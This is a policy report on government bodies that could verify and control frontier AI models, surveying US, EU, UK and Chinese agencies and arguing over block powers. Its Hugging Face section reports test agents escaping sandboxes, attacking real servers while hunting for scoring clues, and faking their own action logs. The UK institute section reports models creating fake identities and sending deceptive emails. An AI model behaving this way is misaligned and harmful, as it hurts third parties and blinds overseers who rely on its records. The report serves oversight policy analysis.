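# Government bodies to verify and control advanced AI: who would run them, what they would oversee and how they could be designed

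## What a verification and control body would do and what it would oversee

A verification and control body for advanced AI is an authority that checks what developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, are doing and can restrict it. Laws define frontier models by the developer's revenue, the cost of training, or compute, which is the processing used to train or run a model. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and a rule that applies above a certain number of FLOP has a compute threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

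Developers already test their own models and write their own safety policies, and they can revise those policies faster than a legislature can pass a law. The argument for an outside authority is that a company may not weigh harms to other people, its competitors press it to hurry, and nobody elected it to take risks on behalf of a whole population. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, adds to this argument that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools, have recently broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

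### Six functions

The work of such a body falls into six functions: setting rules, collecting information, evaluating models, verifying compliance, granting or refusing permission, and enforcing.

Rule-setting turns broad duties into requirements an inspector can check. The AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the riskiest models and their physical infrastructure. CeSIA points out that this phrase doesn't specify how much protection is adequate, what the infrastructure includes or what evidence would show compliance. In the EU, a voluntary Code of Practice provides much of this detail.

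The authority would collect information by requiring developers to report things it would not otherwise know. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models inside the company. Developers write these summaries themselves, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

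Evaluation is testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can find a flaw in software and write code to exploit it. Verification is about the developer's conduct. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines it broadly, as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it in its work on military systems as the process of determining whether countries' AI complies with a treaty. For a body that oversees companies, a workable definition is checking that a rule or promise is being kept, using evidence the checked party cannot easily falsify. A developer's statement that it ran its safety tests is not enough under this definition, because the developer could easily falsify it. To verify the statement, an inspector would need to obtain something like the original test logs and compare them with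 other records.

Control is the power to permit, restrict, slow or stop the training, use or release of a model. It consists of permission and enforcement. Permission comes first. Under pre-release approval, also called licensing, a developer may not release a model until an authority agrees. Enforcement follows a breach or a danger, and includes fines, orders to correct a fault, and stop orders, which are binding instructions to halt a training run, a model's internal use or its release.

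People often confuse evaluation, verification and control, but each can succeed while the others fail. An evaluation may show that a model is alarmingly good at hacking even though its developer has kept every rule. Verification may show that a developer has broken its security promises while building a model that could not hurt anyone. Neither finding stops a developer unless someone has the power to act on it, which is what control provides.

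Governments do assign these functions separately. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 the country's AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, a month after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). An office in that position can find a danger without being able to act on it, and it can also lose access to the models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore lists the lack of a statutory right of access and the lack of a power to stop as separate gaps.

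California splits the work differently. One office receives the reports, while the Attorney General sues for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The EU's AI Office combines more of these functions. It can request information, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that splitting the work can leave reports with a state agency that has little authority, so that society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

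### What there is to oversee

A developer starts work on a frontier model with a plan and a large number of chips. It runs experiments, then trains the model for weeks or months in one or more data centres. Training produces the model weights, the files of numbers that store everything the model has learned. Staff usually use the model inside the company before it is released to the public, and some models are never released. There is something to regulate at each stage, and the evidence differs a good deal between stages.

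Chips and data centres are the most tangible things the body would oversee. A rule might require owners to register large data centres and account for every advanced chip in them, and the body would check compliance through sales records, site inspections and readings of power use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board favours starting with computing hardware because it is physical, countable and concentrated among few companies. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. However, a meter on a chip can record how much energy the chip draws without revealing what it is computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists tracking chips and their supply chain among the measures that governments would have to begin developing early.

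The obvious requirement for training runs is that developers notify the authority before starting one above a compute threshold. The company that rents out the chips would confirm the notice before giving access, and its confirmation would be useful evidence because it comes from a third party. If developers also needed the authority's consent, this would become a licensing system.

Research is harder to verify. A rule could require developers to disclose how much of the work of building new AI systems is done by existing ones, which is called recursive self-improvement when each new system helps build the next. The evidence would be usage logs, records of how the company divides its compute between projects, and testimony from employees legally protected from retaliation. But much research needs little compute, and small amounts are easy to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*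 (2025) describes a similar limit for rules on training data. The methods it covers should be able to verify a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with little compute.

Model weights need guarding because anyone who copies the files has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. A rule might require developers to encrypt the weights, limit access to a short list of people, and monitor for unusual transfers. Access logs would be some evidence of compliance, but a break-in attempt by outside specialists, staged with the developer's consent, would be better evidence.

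Internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, has drawn much recent attention. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes in this category both unreleased models and public models that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. It recommends that developers write a new risk report, with an argument for why the model is safe to use, each time they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into four kinds: what the model can do, what staff use it for, which safety measures apply to it, and who in the company is responsible for it. It also weighs the risks of disclosing each kind, and considers private reports to regulators as well as public documents.

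A rule might require developers to submit their test results and wait for an answer before releasing a model. The best evidence would be outside testers getting the same results on the version customers will receive. Checking before release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because no authority can recall a file once thousands of people have it.

Incidents can happen after a model's release or long before it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report can contain little detail. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use of a model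 was involved. To check such a report, an authority would want the developer's logs and, where there is a victim, the victim's logs.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, in sandboxes (computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the testing nonprofit METR, reports that about 95% of the agents involved in what followed ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

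From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software server. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the exercises were scored. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

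A monitoring tool had raised an alarm about an earlier run on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. It connected the two events the next day, when the stolen credentials matched, and made this public on 21 July.

A rule that applies only from release covers little of this. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters interprets the EU's AI Act as such a rule. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and only providers of models already on the market must report serious incidents. He finds no clear channel through which the incident should have been reported to the AI Office. His interpretation is open to dispute on one point, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.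 MLex (2026) reported on 7 September that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and attacks real systems.

California's SB 53 applies to internal use, but it may not have covered this event. According to Arnold and Llerena, the law makes four kinds of incident reportable. Three require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, while KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says outright that it had none. The more cautious conclusion seems right, since both pieces appeared in July, before the detailed findings. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents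 had faked entries in the records of their own actions. This strengthens the case for deception, although the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. The catastrophic risk requirement is still the difficult one to meet. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53.

Applying a rule from internal use rather than from release would therefore close only part of the gap. The definition of a reportable incident also matters, and Arnold and Llerena would include model theft and loss of control even where nobody has been harmed. The reporting deadline matters too. If the alarm of 27 June had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, a day after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. Even a timely report would have helped only if it reached someone with the skill to understand it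 and the authority to halt the tests.

### What divides the proposals

Nearly everyone who has proposed a body of this kind accepts some version of the six functions. They part over three questions.

One issue is what the body can see. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents. OpenAI set the period they would examine, agreed the seven questions in scope with them, and could redact non-public information from the published account. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked, so an inspector may have to allow for false records that the developer did not write and does not know about.

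Another question is whether the body can stay expert and independent of both the industry and the politicians above it. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that, as of November 2026, the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, CAISI (now called CAISSI), had $10 million a year and no permanent leader. It also cites two former officials who said that the office's staff had been told to report informally to the White House.

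The last question is who may stop what. On 27 June the decision was up to OpenAI's on-call staff. It could instead be up to a regulator, a minister, a security agency, a court or an international authority. The power to block a release is much smaller than the power to halt a training run or shut down a model that a company is using internally.

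## Government bodies that already hold some of these powers

No US agency regulates frontier AI as its main job. Several offices do parts of this work under older laws or presidential orders, while the European Union, Britain and China have each given one body the lead role. To become central, any of these bodies would need both legal authority and technical skill, because an office with strong legal powers may still not know when to use them.

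### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and its name has changed twice since. The latest change was in line with an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

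NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's mandate. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for backdoors in them, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The mandate does not let CAISI demand a model, order a correction or delay a release.

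CAISI's access to models therefore depends on its agreements with developers. Under early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements for testing before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* explains that an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) does the evaluations under CAISI's oversight.

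CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, since anyone can download the files. It assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as part of its routine work. Its access is therefore most reliable for models that are already public, when a warning can no longer prevent their release.

CAISI also has no statute of its own, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it without a vote in Congress. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make it more durable, but even a permanent testing office needs a legal right of access in case a company refuses. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August,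 according to Associated Press.

More recently, it worked with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The guidance lists ten practices, including shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. These practices would have been useful to OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, but they are voluntary.

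### The NSA and Executive Order 14409

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave it a role in testing frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Under the order, agencies first develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.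 The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, because another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service has contrasted the order with the administration's other approach, which included requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

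The White House finished the detailed framework in early August and briefed developers on it on 4 August. It decided not to publish the framework and to share the details only with participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. The order classifies the benchmarking process but, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), not the framework, so the White House chose to keep the framework secret. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

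Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither of those terms was clearly defined. Developers are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible for review by officials from several agencies. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. If this account is right, the framework restricts internal deployment, but only during the review.

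The arrangement misses a good deal even when companies cooperate. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it. The order's threshold is based on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so a developer would have no occasion to submit a model it never intended to release, such as the OpenAI research model that most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran on.

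The NSA's double role has also drawn criticism. Its director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The extra step would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

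The NSA would need new powers to control releases, such as those in the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, developers would have to let the NSA examine covered models, and tell it how they had trained them, how they had tested them for safety and how they planned to deploy them. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that developers could generally deploy the model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. In mid-November the bill was before House committees.

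### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, has much stronger powers than CAISI. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a licence to export a listed technology and can refuse to grant one. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that US suppliers need permission to sell controlled goods to.

The department uses these powers mainly on chips. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped yet, according to licensing records that a House committee chair released on 19 November. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, and six other Southeast Asian firms on the Entity List.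 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes all three steps.

The bureau learns from licence applications who is buying chips and what for, and it can inspect buyers and demand records. Acting on such information can be slow. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and the listing came about a year later.

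The bureau can also restrict exports of AI models themselves. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined by a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but the underlying statute stayed in force. In 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic's models. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Since AI developers employ many foreign nationals, an export restriction could disrupt a company's internal work as well as its foreign sales.

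Still, export controls are an awkward tool for AI safety. They give the bureau little power over a company that trains a dangerous model in the United States with American staff. They generally don't cover published technology, so they do little to restrict open-weight models. The bureau has no programme of its own for assessing what a frontier model can do, so it would have to rely on CAISI, the NSA or the developer.

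### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and competition. It can act against AI companies without an AI-specific law because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in most of the economy. Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to file reports even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law, and in an investigation it can demand internal documents and testimony. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

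Deception is probably the easier ground for a case about safety, because developers make many public promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The signatories of the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that falsely told its customers it had hired one could face a deception case, although the commission would have to show that the claim mattered to them. Unfairness is a harder ground, because the commission must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The risk of a catastrophe that has not happened fits this test poorly.

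The FTC's remedies can be severe. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. The FTC can also ask a court for an injunction. But it usually opens a case in response to a complaint or a reported failure, and it does not routinely test frontier models, so it would tend to act after something had already gone wrong.

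### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which gives it information that no federal office has a general right to obtain.

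*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government is supposed to check their claims. The government's role is much less developed. The Office of Emergency Services has no power to test a model or search a developer's systems. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement or a breach of the company's own framework, and could obtain evidence through the lawsuit, but first needs some reason to suspect a breach. No official can use the law to stop a model. The study also identifies two open questions that will determine how much the state learns: how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

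New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The law creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports, a somewhat more active role than that of California's office, but neither can block or withdraw a model. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

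These state laws matter partly because Congress has not passed a similar law. The lawyer Jonathan Tam lists several bipartisan federal proposals, some of which include evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend dangerous systems. Illinois goes further than California by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission holds the legal powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act and exercises them through its AI Office. The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

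A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive during training. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can request access through the model's programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation of systemic risk with a formal alert.

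Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover for ignoring a request or refusing access for an evaluation. A very rich developer could still decide to pay the fine or leave the European market.

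On paper, this is the most complete set of powers any Western body has over frontier models. The powers are limited because the Act regulates products on a market. It does not generally require approval before release, and Article 93 does not mention halting a training run. A model that stays inside a company in California may never fall under the office's authority. Because the exemption for research and testing is disputed, it is also unclear how much the office could do if a model escaped before release. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

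### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament gives it powers, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. It can publish findings or advise ministers, but it cannot order a developer to do anything.

Even so, developers have voluntarily given the institute deep access. In July 2026 it ran hacking evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber-safety filters switched off. Customers could not have run this test. According to Nolan, the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.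 It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

These tests gave the institute direct evidence of a dangerous tendency that a regulator that only reads companies' reports might have missed. They also show that a government tester can cause harm itself, so an inspectorate with stronger powers would need containment at least as good as what it required of developers.

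The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, which showed the weakness of access that depends on developers' consent. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government helps choose which trusted partners get early access, and in August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. A British statute could require access as a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily force an American company to hand over a model before it reached the British market, particularly if the US government objected.

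In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. As of November 2026, the institute still had no statute.

### China's Cyberspace Administration

China's main AI supervisor is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online content. It issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry and public security. The measures have been in force since August 2023 and are based on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

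Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include most public chatbots. A provider files with the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the service, and the national office then reviews the case. Services built on an already registered model go through a simpler local procedure. Providers in this category cannot lawfully open a service to the public without registering it, so the process is in practice a form of pre-release approval.

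TC260-003, a 2024 technical document for these assessments, lists 31 risks to test for, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The test is mostly about what a service tells its users, so a model could pass and still be very capable of breaking into computers.

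The CAC's powers continue after registration. Under Article 19, when an agency inspects a provider, the provider must explain the sources and scale of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. Article 21 lets the authorities order corrections and, if a provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. If a service provided to China from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

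Article 2 of the measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Internal deployment and research therefore fall outside this system, as they partly do in Europe. This procedure would not have detected an incident like the one at Hugging Face, although Chinese authorities have other ways to pressure a company.

### Who can test and who can stop

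| Body | Legal basis | What it can see | What it can order | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements; no statute of its own | Models that developers submit; open-weight models | Nothing | A right of access |
| NSA (US) | Executive Order 14409 | Covered models that developers submit, for up to 30 days | Nothing under the order | A right of access; a power to delay release |
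| Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | Export Control Reform Act | Licence applications, buyers, trade records | Refusal of licences; limits on exports | Its own model testing; general authority at home |
| FTC (US) | FTC Act | Company documents and testimony | An end to unfair or deceptive practices; in some cases deletion of models | Routine testing; a mandate for catastrophic risk |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks | Nothing; the Attorney General can sue | Testing and stop powers |
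| New York's oversight office | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Reports and information from developers | No stop; the Attorney General can seek penalties | A power to block or withdraw models |
| AI Office (EU) | AI Act | Documents, models and source code | Corrections, market restrictions, recalls, fines | General pre-release approval; clear reach over internal use |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Voluntary agreements | Models that developers share, sometimes with filters off | Nothing | Any statutory power |
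| CAC (China) | *Interim Measures* and the laws beneath them | Public services, training data, algorithms | Refusal of registration, corrections, suspension | Coverage of non-public models; a focus on dangerous capabilities |

CAISI, the NSA and the British institute can test models but cannot block them. The export-control bureau and the FTC can halt some sales or uses of a model but have no regular way to find out whether it is dangerous. Only the AI Office and the CAC can both test and block models, and their powers are strongest once a model is public or about to be. None of the nine bodies has an express power to halt a training run.

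The American split is partly organisational. CAISI and the export-control bureau answer to the same Commerce Secretary, so a test result from one could already inform an order from the other, at least where exports are involved. AI's physical infrastructure is also under tighter public control than the models. Sanger (2026) observes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it will help create. Those approvals concern land, power and similar matters, and the officials who grant them have no duty to ask what the computers will train.

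## The case for a civilian regulator with power to block models

Supporters of a civilian regulator want a single American office that can both test frontier models and block them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some frontier models could cause harm on a very large scale.
2. Developers are racing one another, so the public cannot rely on them to hold back.
3. Only a public body has the legal authority to refuse a model and has to answer to voters for its decisions.
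4. A civilian office therefore needs a right to test models and a power to block them.

People who accept most of this still disagree about whether a regulator should have the power to block models. OpenAI, for example, wants a federal office to test the most capable models before release, but would let the developer decide whether to release them.

### How dangerous the models could be

Most of the evidence for mass harm from AI is still prediction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) to Russian roulette. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports both remarks, which are informed guesses that nobody has a good way to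 check.

Incidents so far have been much less serious. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts on a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, notes that the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed did not cause widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

Supporters of a regulator can reply that past damage is a poor guide to what the models can do. Someone who attacked a hospital or a power company with the skills that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face could have done far more harm.

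Governments also regulate some other technologies before an accident happens. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would treat AI like nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of AI hazard within six months and attach safeguards to each level. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a nuclear inspector can weigh the material in a building, whereas AI has no agreed measure of danger, as the framework acknowledges. The evidence of harm is therefore strong enough to justify compulsory testing, but it is a weaker basis for blocking a particular model, at least until tests better predict what a model will do once people use it.

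### Whether developers can hold back

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thinks voluntary safeguards fail because of profit and what he calls a collective action problem. A developer that slows down to make its model safer falls behind competitors that don't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer a slower pace. He made this argument on 8 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, shortly after six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

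Companies do sometimes slow down. According to Common Dreams, Amodei says Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Such a delay puts a company at a disadvantage in a race, so it counts against the strong claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and nothing obliges its competitors to do the same. Similarly, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, thinks independent monitors inside AI companies are one of the most promising ideas the industry has offered, but he wants a law that requires them at every company.

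A harder objection is that an American regulator can restrain only developers within its reach, and Schiff himself describes the problem as global. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Supporters can answer that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so a domestic rule would still slow several of the companies that put the most pressure on one another. The risk this creates abroad depends on the size of the American lead and how much of it a delay would use up. Holding models back for a few weeks would risk much less of the lead than holding them back for a year.

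### Why it would be a public body

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's plan for federal oversight, agrees that representative government, rather than any single lab, company or interest group, should decide how fast AI develops. It also lists federal resources that no private company can copy, such as classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, for example, a tester has to know the right answer, which is usually secret. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, likewise argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

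Private auditors could still do much of the testing, but their refusal to certify a model stops its release only if a law gives it that effect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private market that has to start from nothing.

A government that can block models could abuse the power by favouring a friendly company or punishing a critical one. One response is that the US government already blocks models, but without clear rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), claimed in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for a federal law, and "regularly" may be too strong. Still, the government did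 require Anthropic to suspend access to a model, and it keeps its testing framework secret. ARI wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model. A statute would not prevent every abuse, but developers would know what standard they had to meet, and a court could judge the government's decision against it.

### Whether testing alone would be enough

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release it, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. Publicity and the risk of being sued would discourage a reckless release. This would be a large improvement on voluntary testing.

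If competition pushes developers to release models too early, however, it will also push them to play down a recommendation to wait. A developer might reasonably disagree with CAISI about a doubtful result, but the people who would suffer if the developer were wrong have no part in the decision. A published report helps them only if they can act on it in time.

The best argument against a power to block models is that nobody knows how to use it well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams). Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, told WPXI that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

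If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, poor tests lead to approval, but if the developer has to prove that it is safe, they lead to refusal. With today's methods, a regulator that strictly required proof of safety might have to refuse every new frontier model, which would amount to a halt. A more lenient one would have to accept some uncertainty and say how much. Westover and Sheffield's objection is therefore strong against a regulator that claims to certify models as safe, but weaker against one that blocks models when it finds specific faults, such as safeguards that testers can remove in an afternoon. The power to block models for known faults would be worth having even if the regulator missed others.

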